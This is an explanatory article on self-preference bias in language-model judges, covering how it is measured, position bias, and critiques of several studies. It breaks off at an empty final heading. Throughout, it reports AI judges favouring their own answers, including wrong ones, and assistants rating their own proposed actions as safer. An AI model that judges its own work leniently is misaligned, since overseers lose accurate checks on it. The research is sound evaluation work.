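# Self-preference bias in language models that judge their own or related models' work

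## What is a language-model judge, and what counts as favouring its own work?

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to favour its own work when it acts as a judge. A language model is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It acts as a judge when its task is to score, compare or approve something, such as an essay, a computer program or a proposed action. The model that produced the work is the author model. The judge and the author model are often the same model or come from the same developer, which puts the judge's neutrality in doubt.

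Language-model judges spread because the alternatives work poorly for open-ended tasks. A short program can check a sum but not whether a travel blog post is engaging. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, do badly when many different answers would be good. People can judge such work, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name and much of its early credibility. On MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented production systems that rely on such judges.

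The most visible use of judges is ranking models. A developer runs several models on the same questions and lets a judge decide which did best. Judges also supply rewards in training. The model is trained to raise the judge's score, so any quirk in the judge's preferences ends up in the trained model. In revision, a judge criticises another model's drafts until one passes. Anthropic describes a set-up for long coding jobs in which one agent does the work and a separate agent grades the result against written criteria. Judges are also used to approve code. At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer looks at every pull request, which is a proposed change to the company's shared code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) points to coding agents that review their own pull requests and to assistants that decide whether their own next action is safe, where a lenient verdict lets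 the action through.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In one example from Zheng and colleagues' paper, the user asks about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, then asks for three ways this affects daily life. Answer A, from LLaMA-13B, gives "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations. Answer B, from Vicuna-13B, explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose Answer B.

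In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and returns a number, commonly from 1 to 10. It might give the Vicuna answer above an 8 and, in a separate call, give the LLaMA answer a 2. Models can then be ranked by their average scores. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the only judge, GPT-4 gave Vicuna-13B an average of 6.39, GPT-3.5 an average of 7.94, and itself the highest average, 8.99.

A rubric replaces a judge's overall impression with a list of yes-or-no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, include an example in the judge's prompt. The user asks for a sentence in lower case, the assistant replies "Here is a sentence", and the criterion is "The sentence is all in lowercase." The correct verdict is no, because the H is a capital. A judge can check the criteria one at a time or all together, and the score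 is the share it marks as met. Real rubrics are long. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 conversations.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgements as models are added, since six models make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Single scores miss small differences between good answers, and they can shift when the developer changes the judge. Rubrics avoid both problems, but someone has to write the criteria.

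### Position bias

Judges in pairwise comparisons also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and anyone measuring self-preference has to deal with this first. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders, it chose whichever came first, and both times its explanation was that this answer was more detailed. They then ran a harder test, using pairs of very similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the order was swapped in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%.

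Swapping two answers doesn't change which is better, so a verdict that changes with the order must be wrong in at least one order, as Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four judges choose between news summaries of nearly equal length, with no option to call a tie. Swapping the summaries flipped between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the news article, so moving the article could turn a preference for the first summary into a preference for the second. Most of these summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they have little else to go on.

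Newer models are less affected by position, though the size of the improvement depends on the measure. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and recorded how far one slot's share of wins was from one half. The results ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, which means that one slot won about 69% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, still scored 0.083. Opposite leanings cancel out in this measure, so a judge that favours the first slot on half the questions and the second on the other half would score zero and still be unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but it shows one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models choose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. In 92% of the cases that Opus 4.6 got right in only one order, its explanation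 in that order identified the flaw, but it chose the flawed design when the two were swapped.

The order in which answers appear can distort measurements of self-preference. If a judge always picks the first answer and the experimenter always puts the judge's own answer first, the judge will seem to prefer itself in 100% of cases. Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders, which brings the figure down to 50%, the correct result for a judge with no preference between authors. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both orders and call everything else a tie. Others average the judge's confidence over the two orders. Neither method works for a very unstable judge. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that the small model Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices after a swap, which leaves very few consistent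 verdicts to study. Single scores and rubrics avoid the problem because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model, M, writes a patch for a software bug, another model writes a rival patch, and M then acts as judge.

M shows *self-preference* if it favours its own patch, whether or not the patch deserves it. Deciding whether it does requires a reference verdict, taken as correct, which may come from a test suite, an answer key, human raters or a panel of other models. If M votes for its own patch when that patch is worse according to the reference verdict, this is *harmful self-preference*. Usage varies between papers. Pombal and colleagues, for example, use "self-preference bias" only for favour that is both unjust and systematic.

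*Self-recognition* is the ability to identify one's own work, which can be tested here by asking M which of the two patches it wrote. M could fail that test and still prefer its own patch, perhaps because it rates a certain style of code comment highly. It could also pass the test and judge fairly. Panickssery and colleagues investigated whether recognition causes the preference.

*Self-attribution bias* is a change in a model's judgement of a single piece of work when that work is presented as the model's own. Suppose M judges a patch supplied in the user's message, and separately judges the same patch when it appears in the conversation as something the assistant has already written. If M finds the patch safer or more correct in the second case, the style or quality of the code cannot explain the difference, because the code has not changed. Khullar and colleagues, who coined the term,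 distinguish this bias from self-preference, which is about which work a model favours among alternatives. Self-attribution bias can occur even if M did not write the patch.

*Favour towards a model family* is M's leniency towards related models, meaning those from the same developer's line, such as Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. It can hide self-preference, because if M overrates related models as much as itself, comparing its treatment of its own work and theirs won't reveal the bias. Pombal and colleagues therefore compare a judge's treatment of itself only with its treatment of unrelated models. They concede that "unrelated" is loose, since many models have learned from similar data or from one another's output.

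In all of these terms, "self" means only that the same model wrote and judged the work. Panickssery and colleagues say they use the word in an empirical sense and do not claim that a model has any notion of itself. The model usually writes and judges in separate calls with different prompts, and a judge in a fresh call has no record of having written anything. When the review happens in the same conversation, however, the judge can still see the earlier work, and this is when self-attribution bias can arise.

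### The first observations, in 2023

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether language-model judges could stand in for human ones. They compared the win rates that both kinds of judge gave six models for their answers to the MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers called the effect "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, but did not claim to have found it, because they had little data, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some other models. They thought a controlled experiment would be hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

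In November of that year Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, came at the question from the side of automatic metrics. Their evaluators, among them BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore, give no verdict in words. They measure how probable a language model finds a summary, token by token (a token is a word or part of one):

$$\text{Score}(h) = \sum_{t} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, S, \theta)$$

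Here *h* is the summary, *h*ₜ its token at position *t*, *S* the text the evaluator compares it with, *θ* the underlying model and *w*ₜ a weight, normally the same for every token. Liu and colleagues had models of various sizes and training summarise 500 articles from each of two news collections, then scored the summaries with 20 such evaluators. High scores were concentrated where the evaluator used the same model that had written the summary. The effect was strongest when size and extra training also matched, and when the evaluator compared the summary with the source article and had no human-written summary.

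That last finding is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. A model writes a summary by picking words it finds probable given the article. If a metric then scores the summary by how probable the same model finds those words, given the same article, the score is bound to lean high. Length also made the grid harder to interpret, because several evaluators favoured longer summaries. Liu and colleagues compared the results with two existing sets of human ratings, but these covered only about 100 summaries per system and left out many of the models, and they drew no firm conclusion. They advised against using the same model to write and to evaluate.

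### When the judge may be right

Both 2023 papers faced the problem that a judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better. A strong model writes good answers and a competent judge prefers good answers, so a strong model can look biased when it judges its own work accurately. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each judged their own answers against the other's. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% and Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so Qwen seemed to favour itself slightly. But a panel of three other models, used as the reference verdict, gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had underrated its own answers relative to the panel.

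Raw scores from newer models are misleading in the same way. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose sets of story ingredients, then rate their own and one another's sets, without names, on a seven-point scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the other models' sets, the widest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was at the opposite extreme, rating its own sets 0.90 points below the rest.

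A judge may wrongly favour its own answer for reasons other than self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) note in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that judges may side with themselves on questions they cannot answer, where they would judge anyone's work badly. Zheng and colleagues had already reported a similar error. GPT-4 had to compare two wrong totals, $115 and $295, for books costing $100, $90 and $90. It worked through the sum, wrote that the prices came to $295, and declared that answer correct, although it reached the right total of $280 when asked the question on its own. If the $295 answer had been GPT-4's own, this error would have looked like self-preference.

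## How can favouritism be told apart from a correct verdict?

The simplest measure of self-preference is the raw self-win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge ranks its own answer above another model's. It needs no reference verdict, but it rises with the quality of the judge's answers as well as with any bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names removed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B did so in 30.2%. This gap may partly reflect the quality of their answers, because the eight judges together also ranked Opus's answers best and this Qwen model's next to last.

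### Comparing judges on the same answer

Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. They take the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. The answer's quality cancels out because both ranks are for the same answer. Opus and Qwen are much closer by this measure. Opus ranked its own answers 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did, and Qwen ranked its own 0.73 positions higher.

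Ranks are more reliable than scores for detecting favouritism, because some judges mark more strictly than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers and 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did. A judge that marks everyone down would produce this pattern, so the low scores need not indicate self-criticism.

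Ranks also have a weakness, because nothing can rise above first place. A win rate of 99.4% against seven competitors means that Opus ranked its own answers at about 1.04 on average. That was 0.97 positions better than the other judges ranked them, so the other judges must have put them at about 2.01. Opus could have gained at most 1.01 positions, so its result would have been nearly the same whether its bias was moderate or extreme.

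Chae and colleagues use a regression for the same purpose on their seven-point ratings of story ingredients. Their equation is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + \text{judge} + \text{author} + \text{set}$$

The "judge" term accounts for each judge's strictness, the "author" term for the general quality of each model's sets, and the "set" term for repeated ratings of the same set. β_S is how many points higher a judge rates its own sets after these adjustments. It was 0.18 with all ten judges, but fell to 0.003 when Chae and colleagues left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores and so barely distinguished good sets from bad ones.

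Self-preference can average close to zero across judges even when some favour their own work and others mark it down. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, they found no significant self-preference on average, but the judges varied by roughly half a point around that average. This is evidence against a general tendency, though particular judges may still favour themselves.

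Both studies use the other judges as the standard, but a judge that disagrees with them may be right. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias in the medical study, at 2.94 positions. If Sol's answers contained correct medical information that the other seven models failed to recognise, Sol would be correct to rank those answers higher than the others did. Doctors could settle this, but their review was unfinished when Ansari and colleagues published.

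### The DBG score

Chen, Wang and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with separate reference verdicts, which they call gold judgments. Their DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the win rate of the judge's own answers under its verdicts minus their win rate under the gold judgments. If a judge picks its own answers in 60% of comparisons and they win 50% under the gold judgments, the score is 10 percentage points.

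They derive the score from a simple model of choice. Let δ be the true quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the other answer, and let *b* be the extra credit the judge gives its own work. An S-shaped function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1, so that equal answers and no bias give one half. Averaged over all prompts *x*, the score is

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

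If the judge is unbiased, the two terms are equal and it scores zero, however good its answers are. The raw self-win rate is only the first term, which grows with δ as well as *b*.

The S-shape also means that the same bias can produce very different scores. Suppose one model is better than another by 2 units, so that a fair judge would give it 88% of the wins and the weaker model 12%. If each model has a bias of 2 units in its own favour when it judges, the weaker model's win rate rises from 12% to 50%, a DBG score of 38 points. The stronger model's rises from 88% to 98%, a score of 10 points. In one of Chen, Wang and colleagues' pairings, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.6 points and the large Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.4. Some of that gap may come from the shape of the curve rather than a difference in bias.

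The reference verdict came from a panel of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which had answers in the main comparisons. The tests used 500 items from each of three sets: general requests (AlpacaEval), German-to-English translation, and questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA). Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that the panel members' own biases are small or cancel out.

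The study compared the panel's preferences with people's on 100 requests, each with one answer from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and one from its 8B relative. People preferred the larger model's answer 63 times and the panel preferred it 66 times. This 3-point difference is small, but some of the biases measured in the study are no larger. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 62.8%, compared with the panel's 60.2%, and the difference between them is a DBG score of 2.6 points. The panel's own bias could explain a score of 2 or 3 points, but not one of 20 or 40.

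### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics, factual questions and programming, an answer key or a test suite can supply the reference verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges on 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). The judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lines and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

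The pairs of answers that matter most are those in which exactly one is correct. If both are correct, a judge may reasonably choose on style, and if both are wrong, there is no correct choice. On pairs with one correct answer, models that were better at the task were also better judges, with a correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming. The better models also voted for themselves more often, and their own answer was usually the correct one when they did. Chen, Wei and colleagues call a vote for one's own correct answer *legitimate* self-preference. On MATH500, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself in these pairs were legitimate.

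The design makes such figures look better than they are. A judge that always voted for itself, without reading either answer, would be right whenever its own answer was right. If it were a strong solver facing weak opponents, it would have a high share of legitimate votes and good accuracy as a judge. The share of legitimate votes therefore depends heavily on the opponent. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself on MMLU, its answer was the correct one 93% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B, but only 45% of the time against GPT-4o.

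Harmful self-preference is a stricter measure because it covers only pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and its opponent's is right. In such pairs, Qwen2.5-72B, which did best on the mathematics problems, chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500, 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. Across all its MATH500 comparisons, it chose its own answer 55% of the time. The judges gave these verdicts as a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

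The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average of seven rates, one for each opponent: 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A strong model seldom fails a problem that Llama-3.2-1B solves, so some of the 100% rates must come from only a few problems, yet each counts as much as the GPT-4o rate. Roytburg and colleagues later re-ran the comparison using the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices, and got a rate of 54.1% from 20 examples.

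The published tables also conflict with the paper's definitions. In one table, Qwen2.5-72B chooses its own wrong answer every time against Microsoft's small Phi-3.5, while in another, 100% of its votes for itself go to a correct answer. These results cannot both be true of the same votes, though a different treatment of ties might explain the conflict. If so, the 86% may come from comparisons in which the judge could not declare a tie.

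### Undeserved credit and missed merit

Simple arithmetic connects the DBG score to harmful self-preference. It needs three quantities, all measured against the reference verdict:

- *Acc* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one.
- *LSP*, for legitimate self-preference, is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- *ILSP*, for illegitimate self-preference, is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. This is the rate of harmful self-preference.

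The judge's total win rate for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. The win rate it deserves is Acc. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc}) \times \text{ILSP} - \text{Acc} \times (1-\text{LSP})$$

The bias is the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for itself when it shouldn't, minus the share in which it fails to vote for itself when it should. Suppose a judge deserves to win 70% of comparisons (Acc = 0.7), and votes for itself in 90% of those (LSP = 0.9) and in 50% of the rest (ILSP = 0.5). The first share is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the bias is 0.08. This is the difference between the 78% of comparisons in which the judge votes for itself and the 70% it deserves to win.

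Because of the subtraction, a model can have a small overall bias and still judge its own mistakes very poorly. Suppose a model's answer is right in 95% of comparisons, and the model always recognises its good answers but also prefers 86% of its bad ones. Its bias is only 0.05 × 0.86, or about 4 percentage points. Someone using this model to rank chatbots would hardly notice the error, but the model would miss most of the faults in its own work.

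A judge that flips a coin has no preference, but the formula can still show a large bias. Its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. The judge scores +40 points in its own favour if its answers deserve to win 10% of the time, and −40 points, which looks self-critical, if they deserve to win 90% of the time. This may explain why the smallest judge in *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had a DBG score of 41.7 points when its opponent was the far larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

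### Votes for other models' wrong answers

The measure of harmful self-preference has a similar problem with guessing, because it counts votes only on questions the judge got wrong. Roytburg and colleagues therefore argue that a judge's votes for its own wrong answers mean little until compared with its votes for other models' wrong answers to the same questions, a comparison they call the evaluator-quality baseline.

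Suppose Qwen gets a geometry problem wrong and GPT-4o gets it right. Qwen first judges its own answer against GPT-4o's. The researchers then replace Qwen's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same problem, and Qwen judges that against the same GPT-4o answer. If Qwen gives each wrong answer a 60% chance of being the better one, it can't spot the error, whichever model made it. If it gives its own wrong answer 60% and the substitute 40%, the 20-point difference is the corrected measure of harmful self-preference. Where several models have failed the problem, the researchers use several substitutes.

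Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the set-ups of four earlier studies, among them those of both Chen teams and the 2024 experiment with news summaries, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. About 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The average fall was 99% on MATH500, 83% on translation, 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on questions about truthfulness. Here are some of their results for individual judges:

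| Judge and task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Left after the baseline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
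| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 10.3 points | 45 |

Qwen2.5-72B is the clearest case of a preference that remains after the correction. On MMLU it voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time. Subtracting the rate at which it voted for the substitutes, which must have been about 43%, leaves 19.3 points. The difference was positive against all seven opponents, ranging from 9.5 points against Gemma-2-2B to 33.6 against Phi-3.5. Seven of the eleven judges kept a statistically significant preference on MMLU. This is surprising for a multiple-choice test with an answer key, and Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to prefer certain ways of arguing during training.

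The re-run also supports the explanation that Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a huge DBG score, was guessing. On AlpacaEval, against the same Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it voted for its own losing answers 49.8% of the time, and its preference was −0.2 points after the baseline was subtracted. Qwen2.5-14B had looked almost fair, with a DBG score of 2.1 points. In the re-run it voted for its own losing answers only 24.9% of the time, but 9.2 points of that remained after the baseline was subtracted, a modest but real preference for its own work.

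Roytburg and colleagues describe their headline figure, 89.6%, in two conflicting ways. In the abstract, they write that 51% of the examples "retain statistical significance" and seem to say that these examples account for 89.6% of the total self-preference. In the conclusion, they write that only 10.4% of the self-preference exceeds the baseline, which means the baseline explains the other 89.6%. The results for the separate tasks fit the description in the conclusion.

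Averages of this kind can also make the bias look smaller than it is. The 99% for MATH500 is the mean of eleven percentage falls, seven of which exceed 100% because those judges were harsher on their own wrong answers than on the substitutes. These offset judges such as Qwen2.5-72B, which still had a 20-point preference for its own answers. Small samples add more noise. Gemma-2-27B's corrected preference on MATH500 ranged from +23.6 points against one opponent to −36.1 against another, and a real preference seems unlikely to vary that much.

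The result therefore changes the explanation of most of these errors, but they can still do harm because the judge approves wrong answers even when it is guessing.

### How well matched are the substitutes?

The baseline works only if a substitute answer is about as hard to reject as the judge's own. Two wrong answers can differ in this respect, since one may be nearly right and the other nonsense. If the substitutes are easier to reject, the judge will vote for them less often and will seem to favour itself. If they are more persuasive, the correction will hide a real preference. Roytburg and colleagues match answers by outcome, meaning that both must lose to the same opponent on the same question. As a check, they compared how often the judges' answers and their substitutes beat the opponents overall, and found a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the answers are comparable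 on average, but it cannot show that any particular pair of wrong answers is equally convincing.

A judge's wrong answer also differs from most substitutes in which option it supports, regardless of who wrote it. If a judge picked option C on a multiple-choice question, it will probably still treat C as correct when judging. It will then reject a substitute that argues for D, but it would have rated another model's argument for C just as favourably. Repeating the same mistake in this way could account for part of the preference that remains on MMLU.

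Roytburg and colleagues tested whether shared mistakes explain the preference by keeping only the substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and programming, Qwen2.5-72B's corrected preference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9. Qwen2.5-32B's barely changed, from 11.6 to 11.8, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Shared mistakes may explain some of Qwen2.5-72B's preference, but they can't be the general explanation.

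A different check used only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B again kept an excess preference of 7.9 points. Qwen2.5-32B kept 3.9 and Llama-3.3-70B kept 2.1, both with standard errors of more than 3 points, so neither is clearly different from zero. Under all three ways of matching, most judges have little or no excess preference and Qwen2.5-72B has some. The estimates for the other strong judges vary with the matching method.

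The correction may also remove too much. Some substitutes come from the judge's own model family, though leaving them out changed the results very little. But unrelated models can also write in a style the judge likes, and the baseline would subtract the effect of that preference along with the effect of guessing. The remaining bias is best read as how much more a judge favours its own wrong answers than wrong answers in general.

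### Who decides on subjective tasks?

Roytburg and colleagues had no answer key for translation, truthfulness and general requests, so they took their reference verdicts from the same three models that Chen, Wang and colleagues had used as a panel. Any two of the three agreed moderately well, with a kappa between 0.60 and 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But models can agree because they share preferences, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than agreement with people.

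In the human check of that panel, the overall win rates differed by only 3 points, but the panel and the people agreed on just 74 of the 100 items. Two raters choosing independently with those win rates would have agreed on about 54. The 26 disagreements mostly cancelled out in the overall win rate, which is all that the DBG score uses. Harmful self-preference is measured item by item, because the reference verdict decides which of the judge's answers count as worse. When the panel gets an item wrong, a judge can vote for its own better answer and have the vote counted as harmful.

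The baseline partly protects against the panel's labelling errors, since the same panel also picks the substitutes and will mislabel some of those too. It can't correct for a panel that underrates one judge's style in particular. On AlpacaEval, for example, Gemma-2-9B still showed 21.9 points of self-preference against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the correction. That could be bias, or Gemma could be correctly rating merits in its own answers that the panel misses.

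For some kinds of writing, a program can check whether a verdict is correct. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used requests with formal rules, such as answering entirely in capitals. A program confirmed that a model's draft broke a rule and that a proposed edit fixed it without breaking another. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another developer judged the same edit afresh. Across 85 drafts by four mid-sized models, the drafting models rejected 15.3% of these correct fixes and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the drafting models showed no detectable tendency to defend their own work.

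Even here, the choice of reviewers affects the result. The four authors rejected fixes to their own drafts at similar rates, between 13.7% and 17.5%. Outside reviewers' rates ran from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on which models were reviewing and whose drafts they judged. Llama-3.3-70B appears far more open to correction than its reviewers, by 28.2 points, mainly because its reviewers were strict. Guey and Bougault recommend having all the other model families judge each draft, so that one strict reviewer doesn't set the standard.

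## How strong is the bias in recent models, and do stronger models judge more fairly?

Most of the judges in these corrected measurements date from 2024. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, mostly from 2025, and found no tendency for apparent self-preference to fade as models improved. Some capable judges favoured their own answers, while others favoured other models' answers. If guessing were the whole explanation, apparent self-preference would have faded, because newer models make fewer mistakes and so should need to guess less often.

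### Choosing between equally good answers

Yang and colleagues control for quality by comparing only answers that are about equally good. Each of the 20 models answered the same 100 everyday requests. Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

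Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, once in each order. A choice counted only if the judge picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, the judge compared pairs of equally good answers by two other models. The researchers designated one answer in each pair as the target and recorded how often the judge picked it in both orders. The bias score β is the difference between the two rates:

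$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{target}}$$

Eight models had a positive score, nine had a negative one, and three scored too close to zero to classify. In the selected results below, the last column shows how often the judge picked the better answer when one answer was at least 2.5 points ahead.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks the target | Bias score | Accuracy on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
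| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

The choice of target is arbitrary, so a judge that always gave the same verdict in both orders would pick the target about half the time. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked the target 43.4% of the time when judging other models' answers, which implies that it gave the same verdict in both orders for about 87% of those pairs. If it was equally consistent about its own answers, it chose its own answer in roughly 85% of the verdicts that were the same in both orders. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives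 23%.

A score near zero can also come from position bias. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer in both orders, so both of its rates, and the difference between them, are close to zero. Its score therefore can't be used to tell whether it judges fairly.

Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general preference for certain styles, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose a judge favors numbered lists and also writes them. It will pick its own answer almost every time, while the baseline stays at or below about 50% whichever style wins. A high score may therefore reflect a preference for a certain kind of answer, regardless of who wrote it.

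### Does capability predict fairness?

Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better answer in at least 80% of the easy pairs. Of these 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured other models by more than 0.08, and three were in between. The two DeepSeek models in the table were equally accurate, but the newer one had a much larger bias. Across all 20 models, the correlation between accuracy and bias works out at about 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this small. Yang and colleagues call the six self-favouring models "Machiavellian Judges", although the experiment recorded only the models' choices and could not measure intent.

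The study separates good judges from bad ones more reliably than it ranks the good ones. The thirteen capable models scored between 81% and 87%, and with 100 pairs each, the margin of error is about 7 points. Some low scores are also odd. Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air was right on only 52% of the easy pairs, yet it gave the same verdict in both orders for about 83% of the near-ties, when a judge guessing at random would do so for half. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both built to reason at length, scored 55% and 51%. The prompt required a single letter with no explanation, which may not have suited them.

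The quality scores are a further weakness. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap that Yang and colleagues treat as a tie. The scores also bunched together, so 1,311 of LongCat's 1,900 possible pairs counted as equal. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues picked hard cases for this check, but it still leaves many pairs labelled equal in which one answer may have been better. If the two scoring models overrated Claude's answers, for example, some of Claude's votes against its own answers were correct.

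Yang and colleagues write that they kept the scoring models' families out of the test, but they tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which Google makes along with Gemini, one of the scoring models. The two Gemma models had the third and fourth highest bias scores. If Gemini scores Gemma's answers too high, those answers were slightly worse than the ones they were treated as equal to, and Gemma's true bias is larger than reported. If Gemini scores them too low, the true bias is smaller.

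The paper's results by task type are unusable because two of its tables contradict each other. Gemma 3 27B's bias on writing tasks is −0.12 in one table and a significant +0.117 in the other. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's is 0.86 in one and 0.336 in the other. Neither table is consistent with Qwen's overall score of 0.124. The three task types cover 86 of the 100 requests, and Qwen's bias on each type is at least 0.336 in both tables, so no result on the other 14 requests could bring the overall score down to 0.124.

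### Results from 2026 models

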